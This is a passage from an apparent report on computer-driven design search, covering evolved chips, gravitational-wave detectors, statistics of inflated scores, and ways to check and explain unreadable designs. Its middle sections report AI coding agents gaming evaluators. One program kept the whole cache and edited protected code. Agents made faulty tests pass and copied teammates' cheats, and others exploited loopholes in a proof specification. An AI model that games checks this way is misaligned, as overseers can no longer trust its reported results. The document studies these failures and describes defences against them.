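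Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)*, treat the grid as a fixed network with many tiny switches between neighbouring pixels. They run one set of ordinary simulations to measure how every switch position affects every other. Any pattern of metal then corresponds to a set of open and closed switches, and a formula from standard circuit theory gives its behaviour. For a grid of 25 by 25 pixels, this takes about 3,500 simulations, compared with 180,000 to train a neural network. The method was also 600 to 2,000 times faster than simulating each pattern in full.

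Engineers lack a short account of what each piece of metal does. In a conventional layout, a spiral serves as an inductor, and the designer tries to limit its effect on other components. In a pixelated layout, nearly every piece of metal can affect the rest, so the pieces may not have separate functions.

Many details of a design may have no reason. Chenna and Hashemi ran the search twice from the same starting layout with the same score, and got two filters that looked different but had almost identical measured performance. A certain pixel may contain metal only because the search happened to put it there and the other pixels made up for it. The researchers suggest that a company could give each customer a different layout of the same component, then trace a stolen copy to its source.

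An unreadable layout could still contain a useful trick that engineers would recognise if they could pick it out. Hashemi's remark does not rule this out, and physicists have found such tricks in designs for gravitational-wave detectors.

### Detectors that used an unfamiliar principle

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors in the United States, each shaped like an L with arms four kilometres long. Laser light bounces back and forth along both arms. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, and the detector registers the difference when the two beams meet.

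Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had led work on improving gravitational wave detectors, wanted to know whether a different arrangement of mirrors and lasers would be more sensitive. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes the search that followed. The paper appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025.

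Choosing an arrangement is normally a discrete problem, because a mirror is either there or not. Krenn and colleagues made it continuous by starting with more parts than needed. Their template is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. The search can in effect remove a mirror by making it almost perfectly transparent. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including mirror masses, distances and laser power, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

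The software, Urania, combined a population with a gradient method:

1. It filled a pool with thousands of designs, most of them random.
2. It picked designs from the pool, favouring the better ones, and slightly disturbed their settings.
3. A gradient method improved each of them separately, with about 1,000 running in parallel. An improved design replaced its original.
4. A separate routine removed parts that made no difference and added the simpler versions to the pool.

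Urania did not use crossover. It scored each design on its sensitivity at 100 frequencies and penalized designs that put too much laser power on the optics. When the group used fewer frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies tested. The project took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on one processor.

The group compared the designs with Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each task, so any remaining gain should come from the new arrangement and not just from better settings. More than 50 designs did better than the tuned Voyager. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity for each target.

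| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use, including black hole mergers | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

Average gains can be much smaller. For supernovae, the average was a factor of 1.6. That still matters, because a detector that can detect sources 1.6 times as far away covers about four times the volume of space.

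Nobody has built any of these detectors, and the comparison left out thermal noise, the tiny random motion in the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was far too high in those with very short light paths. Searching again with a minimum path of five metres helped, but the general-purpose design would still need better coatings to deliver its full gain. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a later account from Adhikari's laboratory, also lists noise from the mirrors' suspensions among the effects the score does not yet include.

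### From "ridiculous" to an explanation

The first designs were too complicated for anyone to follow. In *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that they looked like "alien things" with no sense of symmetry or beauty. The group found ways to simplify them, but the results still seemed wrong. Adhikari said that if a student had brought him such a design, he would have answered, "No, no, that's ridiculous." The simulated scores gave him a reason to keep looking, and if the predictions are right, rejecting the design would have been a mistake.

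The group took months to work out how the general-purpose design worked. Its most puzzling feature was an extra three-kilometre path for the light between the main instrument and the point of measurement. Light pushes on the mirrors, so random variations in its brightness, a form of quantum noise, shake them slightly. The light leaving the arms carries a trace of the same variations, so a suitable measurement can cancel much of the disturbance. The right measurement depends on the frequency, and the extra path adjusts the measurement to suit each one.

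Russian physicists had worked out the theory behind this decades earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, but nobody had pursued it experimentally. The design also adds to the older proposal by sending a little of the light back into the main instrument, which improves sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start if its designers had had these ideas. The 4.2 in the table is much larger, but it is a peak value for a future detector, simulated without thermal noise.

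LIGO's laser enters at the corner of the L, where a beam splitter divides the light between the arms. Most of the new designs the group examined also share the use of two weaker lasers, which shine in from the far ends. Voyager needs one laser of 152 watts, whereas the general-purpose design uses two of 36 watts. The arrangement looks odd but responds to gravitational waves in the same way, and operators have one fewer thing to control.

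These designs were hard to understand for a different reason than the pixelated chips. The simulator had all the physics needed to predict their sensitivity, but the physicists did not recognise the strategy the designs used. Once they did, they could describe it in a few sentences, and little about the designs remained unexplained. The section after next covers how people recover such explanations.

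Mario Krenn, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, had already had a similar experience with a laboratory experiment in 2021, when his group's software proposed a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted. The layout was simpler than the established one and nothing like it, and it used ideas from another branch of optics. Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". His group confirmed the design mathematically, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported building the experiment successfully, a test the detectors have not yet had.

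### A circuit that depended on its chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex ran an evolutionary search on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and encoded each circuit as a string of 1,800 bits.

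The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any outside components, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster wave lasts tens of thousands of times as long.

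Thompson kept a population of 50 circuits. To score one, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and compared the average output voltages for the two frequencies. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit did it perfectly, and the whole run of 5,000 took two to three weeks. The chip produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. A logic cell is a small group of transistors that normally switches between 0 and 1, but the scoring didn't require this, and the search also used the voltages in between.

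To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those had no path of wires through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding one of these cells constant badly disrupted the circuit, although nothing used that cell's output. Two signals crossed the cell on their way to other cells, but its logic should not have affected them. Thompson suspected interference through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells, but did not establish which.

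Moving or warming the circuit did less harm in Thompson's tests than its reputation for immediate failure suggests. When he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked perfectly from roughly 26 to 36 °C, the range the chip had been exposed to during the search. At 43 °C, with a light bulb next to the chip, the output occasionally dropped to the wrong voltage for a moment. Something similar happened at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open.

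Even so, a product that worked only in one room would be useless. Thompson had not made temperature or position on the chip a requirement, and no circuit diagram would have shown that the circuit depended on them. A search in simulation can exploit such details only if someone has included them in the model. As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would do well. This did not require anyone to explain how the circuits worked. The ST5 group similarly scored antennas with slightly wrong bends.

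### What engineers lose without an explanation

An explanation can help an engineer predict where a design will stop working. For the pixelated chips, simulation can do much of this. Chenna and Hashemi point out that their pixels are several micrometres wide, while errors in the foundry's patterns are only tens of nanometres, so small errors in shape should hardly matter. Their search did not include variations in layer thickness, but a standard simulation could check those too. Thompson had no simulator, so he could learn his circuit's limits only by testing it. The circuit gave the right steady output at all frequencies above 4.5 kilohertz and at all those below 1.6 kilohertz, even though the search had used only two tones, but it coped less well with new temperatures.

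Repair is also harder. The symptoms of a faulty conventional circuit often point to a particular component, but a pixelated layout has no such components. This can slow down a chip's development, though it matters little once the chip is finished, because people replace faulty chips anyway. Difficulty of repair matters more for a gravitational-wave detector, which operators have to keep adjusting for years. The Caltech group found that some beam splitters in its designs need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%, while others tolerate errors of 10%. In simulation, readjusting other settings can compensate for many of the errors. Operators could therefore do some repairs without knowing why the design works, if the simulator matches the real instrument closely enough.

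If a search can be repeated quickly, an explanation of the design would save little work when the specification changes. Chenna and Hashemi designed three combiners for three different electrical loads by running the search three times. They also shrank one filter's pixels in steps from 10 micrometres to 6.5, which reduced the area by 58%, and let the search repair the damage after each step. The shrinking took about three days and did not reduce the measured performance.

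A search that takes 1.5 million processor-hours is different. The detector group could also use its explanation elsewhere. Keeping two separate lasers in step may be too difficult with current technology. Because the physicists understood what the lasers were for, they could suggest splitting one laser's beam near the corner and steering half into each arm.

If an unexplained design fails and causes harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. Investigators usually ask whether the designer had good reasons for each choice, but here nobody chose the shape. People did choose the requirements, the score and the tests, and investigators can examine the record of those choices. Chenna and Hashemi, for example, traced a flaw in some of the USC filters to the score they had written, even though they could not read the layout. These filters reflected too much of the signal back to its source. The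 score had not penalised reflection, because in a network that loses almost no energy, a signal that gets through cannot also bounce back. The finished filters did lose some energy, so the assumption failed. A flaw in Thompson's circuit would have been much harder to trace, because the cause might have been a property of one piece of silicon.

### Duralumin and the case for using what works

A common reply to these worries is that engineers have often used things long before anyone could explain them. One example is duralumin, the alloy that made metal aircraft practical. In 1906 the German metallurgist Alfred Wilm heated an aluminium alloy containing a little copper and magnesium, cooled it quickly in water and found that it kept hardening for days at room temperature. He did not know why, but manufacturers produced the alloy anyway, and during the First World War it went into the frames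 of Zeppelin airships.

In 1919, Paul Merica and colleagues at the US Bureau of Standards suggested that tiny particles form inside the metal as it ages and make it harder to deform. André Guinier and George Preston independently found X-ray evidence of the first stages of this process in 1938, more than 30 years after Wilm's discovery.

Anyone who had refused to use duralumin until its hardening was explained in 1919 would have turned down a good material for no benefit. But the explanation was valuable, because metallurgists could use it to look for other alloys that harden in the same way, which they could not do with Wilm's recipe alone.

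The comparison works best for the pixelated chips. A foundry can make thousands of copies of one layout, just as a mill could make many bars of duralumin, and engineers can measure as many as they like. Unlike Wilm, they can also calculate in advance what a layout will do. The comparison works less well for Thompson's circuit, because Wilm's successors knew which temperatures and times to control, whereas Thompson could not be sure which properties of his chip the circuit needed. For a gravitational-wave detector, there would be only one or two copies, and the first full test would come after years of construction. Spending some months to understand the design first would add little to that time.

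## Checking that a winning score is real

An engineer who cannot explain a design has to rely on its score, and the winning score in a search is usually somewhat too high. One reason is that every evaluator makes errors, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring designs tends to keep those whose scores the errors happened to raise.

### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a search scores 10,000 equally good designs, using an evaluator whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. About two-thirds of the scores will be within 2% of the truth. The highest of 10,000 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore seem about 7.7% better than the average design (3.85 × 2%), although it is no better. With 100 designs its false lead would be about 5%, and with a million it would be about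 9.7%.

In a real search some designs are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the genuine share is on average

s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 1% and e = 2%, one-fifth of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The winner of 10,000 seems 8.6% better than the average design but is 1.7% better. The best design in the population is about 3.9% better than average, but the error in its score was probably not favorable enough to put it first. Scoring the winner again would show that its first score was too high, but would not find the better design. If the engineer re-evaluated the top 100 designs with a much more accurate evaluator, the best of them would typically be about 3.5% better than average. Re-evaluating a long shortlist therefore reduces both false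 acceptance and false rejection.

The calculation assumes that each design's error is independent of the others, but in an evolutionary search, offspring resemble their parents and inherit some of their errors. If a simulator underestimates the losses at sharp corners, for example, designs with sharp corners will score well and have offspring with more of them. Repeating the simulation would only reproduce the error. Random errors are easier to deal with. Averaging four measurements halves them, and an elitist search can rescore its surviving parents so that one lucky result doesn't keep a design in the population indefinitely.

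*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a search guided partly by lucky scores. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and scored each by its errors on one dataset. The researchers then tested two of the designs on separate data.

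The final design had a weighted error rate of 2.5% on the test data, compared with 3.5% for the original, but the improvement was smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early gain came from chance, because a probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, so they began training each candidate several times before scoring it. Chance may not explain the whole gap, since the test data also included kinds of request that the search had not used. The researchers could see the gap only because they had kept some data out of the search.

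### Designs that exploit the evaluator

Reward hacking can inflate a score much more than luck can. Researchers in evolutionary computation had traded stories of surprising results for years. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, including cases of reward hacking.

Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft and pilot. Near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, because the solutions applied forces too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, which was scored as a very gentle landing. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and rewarded them for speed, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some grew tall and stiff and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a moment. Sims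 fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

Feldt's evaluator had a bug, while Sims's worked correctly but measured the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues put these problems in separate categories, and have another for results that were better than the researchers had thought possible. An astonishing score can therefore have any of these three causes. The collection doesn't show how often each occurs, because the editors chose the best stories from 90 submissions.

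The problem persists when language models guide the search. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a program that saves memory when a language model reads a long text. The model stores data on every word in a cache, and the program decides which 88% of the data to discard. With the whole cache, the model scored 95.7 on a test of finding information in the text. With two of the evolved programs, it scored 95.6, which made the researchers suspicious.

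Both programs returned every note. A good program ranks the notes and returns only the top ones, but a mutation had deleted the few characters that cut off the rest of the list, and the evaluator never checked the list's length. When the researchers restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The researchers' best legitimate program scored 84.6.

In a later run, the same flaw caused the search to lose a good design as well as accept a bad one. After 1,073 steps, it had found a legitimate program that scored within about half a point of the group's best. At step 1,264, a program that hacked the reward by keeping the whole cache took first place, and the search did not retain the legitimate one. The reward-hacking program had changed code that a comment marked as protected, but the software did not enforce the comment and the prompt did not mention it.

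The winner whose score was real had a different weakness. It was good at retrieving facts, which the search had rewarded, but poor at answering questions about whole books. On one test of such questions, with 88% of the cache removed, it answered 10% correctly, compared with 36% for an older method. Poudel and colleagues treat that test as exploratory because they suspect faults in their set-up, but a second test, on long documents, also suggested this weakness. The program's original score was valid for retrieving facts but didn't show how well it would do other tasks.

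### How cheating spreads in a population

If a search shows a language model an earlier program that cheats, the model may learn the trick from it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how easily this happens in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

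When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 33% of team members cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

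Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat gives other agents permission to cheat, while the record shows them how, so they can still learn the method from a rejected cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents where each agent could see six neighbours' work, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem no agent cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

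Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Vaid ran most of the experiments with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other versions or settings, because in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's task also made cheating unusually tempting, since no honest program could pass. In most design searches an agent can raise its score honestly, which may make copying less common.

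However, a design search could make the spread worse because it breeds from high scorers, so a cheating design with an inflated score becomes a parent as well as an example. Engineers should probably delete a cheating design and its descendants from the shared database instead of marking them as rejected. Vaid has not tested deletion but recommends a related step, accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Starting agents afresh may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, compared with 32% for agents with no such history.

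### The checks, from cheap to expensive

The following checks are listed roughly from least to most effort. An engineer would normally run the early ones on every candidate and save the later ones for a few finalists.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in the evaluator | Broken rules, impossible scores | Tricks that nobody foresaw |
| A second agent that reads each design | Unforeseen tricks that are visible in the code | Errors in the simulated physics |
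| An independent simulator | Errors peculiar to the first simulator | Assumptions that both share |
| Brute force on a small version | A search or score that misses the best design | Problems that appear only at full size |
| Small random changes to the design | Designs that work only if made perfectly | Variations that nobody included |
| Prototypes | Physics that the simulators left out | Rare or slow failures |
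| Field trials | Conditions of real use | Failures too rare to occur during the trial |

**Fixed rules.** The evaluator should enforce every condition that a valid design must meet, as Poudel and colleagues did when they made theirs count the notes that each program kept. It should also keep its own copy of anything that a design should not change. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) asked language models to train a small model to a given accuracy as fast as possible. Candidates could rewrite any of the code, but just before each test the evaluator restored its own training data, test data and formula for measuring accuracy, so a program gained nothing by tampering with them. This also prevents the search from using a better formula if it finds one, which Jin and colleagues accept as a necessary trade-off.

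A limit from mathematics or physics makes a particularly good rule. In the circle-packing task, the 26 circles must fit in a square with sides of length 1, so their areas cannot add up to more than 1, and their radii cannot add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must be false. An engineer can likewise reject an amplifier that puts out more power than it takes in, without looking at its layout.

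*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tests an automated inspector on that circle problem. In its system, Vesper, coding agents write and test programs. A separate agent then reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not breed from programs the inspecting agent flags.

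The inspector flagged between 8% and 17% of the programs written by gpt-5.2-codex and none by the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more, but two models and one task are weak evidence for a general rule. The rate was 16.6% when agents could read the database of earlier attempts and 7.8% when they could not. Vaid found a similar pattern. However, each figure is an average of only two runs, and Vesper was meant to store only programs that had passed inspection.

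Without the inspector, the stronger model produced programs with scores above ten billion. But on this problem, when the researchers discarded all scores above 3, the best remaining program was at least as good as the best one found with the inspector. Inspection also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the inspector on the same budget. An inspector is more useful where a false score looks plausible, as it did with the cache programs. It can also flag a valid design because it looks strange. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how often that happened, so a person should check a sample of the designs an inspector rejects.

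A second simulator is most useful as a check if different people wrote it using a different method. The re-evaluation of the Chalmers battery cells was not independent in this sense. Even separately written simulators may use the same measured material properties or leave out the same process. If two simulators disagree about a design, the engineer cannot immediately tell which is right, but knows where a physical test would be most informative.

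**Brute force on a small version**

When a problem has too many possible designs to check, a smaller version may have few enough to try them all, as the Colorado group did with small grids of battery channels. This takes little computation and shows whether a search that has stopped improving has found the best design or got stuck. It tests only the search, not the physics, because both methods use the same score.

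A manufactured part won't match the simulated dimensions exactly, so the engineer can simulate a few hundred copies with random errors of the size that the factory makes and count how many still meet the specification. If all 300 copies pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. This follows from a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, there is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

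The choice of errors matters as much as their number. A worn tool may make every hole too large, a pattern that independent random errors would almost never produce. The check can also be part of the score from the start, as it was for the ST5 antennas. This requires more simulations but steers the search away from fragile designs, whereas a check at the end can only reject them.

Testing a physical prototype is the first check that doesn't depend on anyone's model of the physics, but luck can still inflate the result. If an engineer builds ten prototypes, measures each once with a measurement error of 2%, and reports the best figure, that figure will be about 3% too high on average, even if all ten perform equally well. Choosing the winner on one set of measurements and reporting its performance from another avoids this bias. Building a conventional design and testing it on the same bench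 also helps, because any fault in the equipment will then affect both designs.

**Field trials.** A trial with real users can reveal ways of using a product that laboratory testers didn't think of. By the rule of three, an engineer needs 30,000 hours of use without a failure to be 95% confident that a device fails less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 devices running day and night, that takes twelve and a half days. Showing that the device fails less than once in ten million hours would take the same 100 devices more than 34 years.

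### When a proof can replace a test

All of these checks sample a design's behaviour. If engineers can write the requirement as mathematics, they may be able to prove that the design meets it in every case, which is the strongest check available. A proof also has no random error, so luck cannot make the best of 10,000 proved designs look better than it is.

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI had little choice but to use proofs in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026). They wanted circuits that need fewer resources, for quantum computers that do not exist yet. The circuits are too large for today's quantum processors to run or for ordinary computers to simulate, so no evaluator could score them by trying them out.

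One circuit is for research on fusion, in which lasers compress hydrogen fuel until it ignites. Whether the fuel keeps burning depends on how quickly it absorbs energy from the particles that the reaction releases. The circuit simulates one such particle moving among 216 protons and 218 electrons. The researchers measured the circuit's resource use by multiplying the number of error-corrected qubits, the units of quantum memory, by the number of T gates, a type of operation that takes many resources to protect from errors.

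They began by writing a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The specification defined the circuit's task, which the circuit had to perform for every physically allowed state of the electrons with an error of at most 0.01. It left blanks for the circuit, the resources it would use, and proofs that the circuit worked and that the stated resources were correct. Teams of Gemini 4 agents filled in the blanks. Because the agents could edit the files in their workspace, they could have made the task easier by changing a definition or assuming what they had to prove. A separate program therefore compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification and rejected any that had altered it.

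The best circuit's overall resource use is 11.8 times lower than the starting circuit's. It needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650 and 12.8 times fewer repetitions of its basic step, although each repetition takes 1.42 times as many T gates. Most of the saving comes from describing the electrons by their positions for part of the calculation, which lets the circuit use a law of physics that stops electrons from crowding together. The researchers worked this out by studying the finished circuit. The proof did not depend on this explanation, so it would have passed Lean's check even if nobody had understood where the saving came from.

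The agents shared their results much as Vaid's did, but with a stricter check. A team could add a circuit to the common wiki only after the separate program had confirmed the proof, so others could build on it without reading the code. Teams also met to discuss ideas they had not yet proved, every four hours according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). Across the three scientific problems, ideas from other teams produced an average of 39% of the savings. A shared record seems to help when the results accepted into it are reliably correct.

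Proof was not always the fastest way to check a design. For another task, a routine that calculates an arcsine, the agents could first restrict themselves to circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate and check in seconds. That alone reduced the resources the circuit needed about 260-fold from the published baseline. Lifting the restriction and relying on proofs brought the total reduction to 290-fold. Where a fast and reliable test exists, it makes sense to search with the test and keep proof for designs the test cannot check.

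### What the proof leaves open

A proof is only as good as its specification. Some agents exploited the way an early version of the specification counted one type of gate, and improved their official scores without improving the circuit. The researchers had to find such loopholes and rewrite the rules. Reward hacking had moved from the evaluator to the specification, which is shorter and leaves less to inspect.

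A specification can also rule out good designs. For a light-sensitive molecule, the group required a circuit to be correct even for states that cannot occur in nature, because the baseline circuit was correct for them too. A circuit that failed only on those states might have used fewer resources and been just as useful, but no agent could have submitted it.

The figure of 11.8 is the ratio between the costs of the old and new circuits, but the Lean proof confirms only the new circuit's cost. The researchers calculated the old circuit's cost from a table and a formula in an earlier publication, so the ratio also depends on that calculation.

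The proof gives even less information about how the circuit would perform on a physical machine. It treats the qubits as already protected from errors and leaves out the error-correcting code, the layout of the qubits and the routes by which they exchange information. It also can't confirm that the equations describe real fusion fuel. The score may also be a poor measure for such a machine, because early quantum computers will probably run short of qubits before they run short of operations, and some designs could carry out many T gates at once. Even the improved circuit needs far more resources than the first error-corrected computers are likely to have. By contrast, the circuits that Google DeepMind used in its experiments on the Willow processor were small enough to test by running them.

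Most engineering requirements are not mathematical in this sense. A chip designer can prove that a circuit multiplies every pair of numbers correctly, but nobody can prove that a battery will not catch fire, because no complete mathematical description of a battery exists. An engineer could still prove something narrower, such as that the battery's control software never lets the voltage exceed a set limit, and test the rest.

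### Where passing every test is not enough

An engineer can run every check in this section on a design that nobody understands. The cache programs failed because the evaluator counted notes, and the fusion circuit passed because Lean accepted its proof. So a lack of explanation is a poor reason to reject a design that has passed thorough tests. But in three situations, it is hard to choose those tests well without some understanding of how the design works.

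A field trial may never produce a fault that occurs only in rare conditions, such as a combination of cold, low battery and a strong radio signal nearby. An engineer who knows how a circuit works can guess which conditions might make it fail and create them on purpose. Without that knowledge, she has to test the circuit against a general list of conditions and hope that it includes the ones that matter, as temperature did for Thompson's circuit.

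Slow failures are hard to test for because few companies can wait ten years for a result, so engineers speed up ageing, often with heat. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C, so a part that will operate at 25 °C ages about 16 times as fast at 65 °C, and ten years of wear takes about seven and a half months. This works only if the same reaction limits the part's life at both temperatures. If a different reaction limits it at the higher temperature, the test can make a design look better or worse than it is. Predicting battery life from early cycles carries a similar risk, and an engineer can hardly judge the size of that risk without some idea of what is wearing out.

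Testing how conditions interact can take a very large number of tests. Suppose that 20 conditions, such as heat, vibration or a worn connector, can each be present or absent. Testing them one at a time takes 20 tests, testing every pair takes 190, and testing every combination takes 2²⁰, or more than a million. Engineers can cover many pairs in one test by combining conditions, but they cannot test every combination. With a conventional design, they leave out most combinations because they know that the parts involved do not affect one another. A pixelated radio chip has no such separate parts, so they have less reason to leave any out. A reliable simulator can make up for much of this by running thousands of combinations with little effort. Without one, even a partial explanation of the design would reduce the number of tests.

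## Recovering an explanation from a finished design

Engineers can often work out part of why a design works, even when nobody understood it at the end of the search. They can alter the design and see how the score changes, or compare it with other good designs. The easiest procedures need only the evaluator that the search already used, so it makes sense to start with those.

### Taking parts away

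In an ablation, an engineer removes or simplifies one part of a design at a time and scores what is left. If removing a part makes no difference, the engineer can leave it out and has less to explain. Thompson did this with the cells of his circuit, and the Caltech physicists did it with the parts of their detectors.

Removing parts one at a time can mislead when two pieces of metal can do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing but removing both breaks the circuit. The engineer should therefore leave out any part whose removal changed nothing while testing the next, and also try removing some pairs. The USC power combiner has 88 independent positions, so changing them one at a time would take 88 simulations and trying every pair would take 3,828. At the speed of the original search, the single changes would take about two hours and the pairs about three and a half days.

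If a search keeps records, an engineer can also trace the design's ancestry, in which each step is a small change with a score before and after. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) traces a program for combinatorial problems back through a line of 32 versions. Only the equation for the program's short-term memory changed, so an explanation can focus on it. The original could solve more than half of the problems it was given up to size 320, and a version that put bounds on one of the memory's changes raised this to 453. A later version cut the steps needed at that size from 45,234 to 12,409 just by tuning the settings, so it contains no new idea to explain. But a change that helped an ancestor may no longer matter in the finished design, and the engineer can find out only by removing it and scoring the design again.

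Ablation works less well on pixelated radio circuits, because an engineer can find out that a pixel matters without learning what it does. For example, *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout where adding one pixel of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through.

### Varying the parameters

If numbers describe the design, the engineer can vary each one by a few per cent and record the score, then vary several together. A simple truss in *Innovization* (Deb and Srinivasan, 2005) shows why the second step is necessary.

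Two bars meet at a point that carries a load of 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of ten tonnes. One bar runs to a support 4 metres to the side and the other to a support 1 metre to the side. The designer chooses the thickness of each bar and the height of the truss, and wants to use little material while keeping the highest stress in either bar low.

In the best designs, both bars are under the same stress. If the engineer makes one bar 10% thicker, the highest stress stays the same, because the other bar is still under that stress. Someone who tested one thickness at a time would conclude that thicker bars waste material. But making both bars 10% thicker reduces the highest stress by 9%. The Sobol indices in the Chalmers battery study can detect such joint effects.

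### Comparing many good designs

Deb and Srinivasan used the truss to demonstrate what they call innovization, looking for features that the best designs share. Their motivating example was a manufacturer's range of electric motors, from a few horsepower to a few hundred. If the best motors of every size followed the same rule, an engineer could use it to design the next one without another search.

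The procedure starts with NSGA-II, which finds a Pareto front of designs. The engineer then uses other optimisation methods to check that the front is close to optimal, and looks for relationships that hold across the designs on it. There is reason to expect some because all optimal designs have to satisfy the same mathematical conditions.

The search for the truss varied three numbers. These are the two designs at the ends of the front and one from in between:

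| Design | Long bar (cm²) | Short bar (cm²) | Height (m) | Volume (litres) | Highest stress (MPa) | Stress × volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least material | 4.6 | 9.1 | 1.94 | 4.0 | 99.9 | 401 |
| In between | 49.3 | 99.9 | 2.04 | 44.8 | 8.9 | 401 |
| Least stress | 39.5 | 100.0 | 3.00 | 51.4 | 8.4 | 433 |

The middle truss uses eleven times as much material as the lightest, but both follow the same pattern. The short bar has twice the cross-sectional area of the long one, the height is about 2 metres, and stress multiplied by volume is about 400. The heaviest truss breaks the pattern because its short bar has reached the permitted maximum of 100 cm². Beyond that point, the search could reduce the stress only by making the truss taller.

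Deb and Srinivasan checked this by repeating the search with maximum cross-sectional areas of 150, 300 and 1,000 cm². Each time, the designs followed the same rule until the short bar reached its new limit.

Designs from a single run may also share a feature because they inherited it from the same ancestor, whether or not it helps. An engineer can guard against this by comparing the best designs from several runs with different random starts. This comparison suits pixelated circuits, since Saha and colleagues note that many different layouts can give almost the same response. A feature that those layouts share is more likely to explain the response than any single pixel is.

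### Fitting a formula and building a clean version

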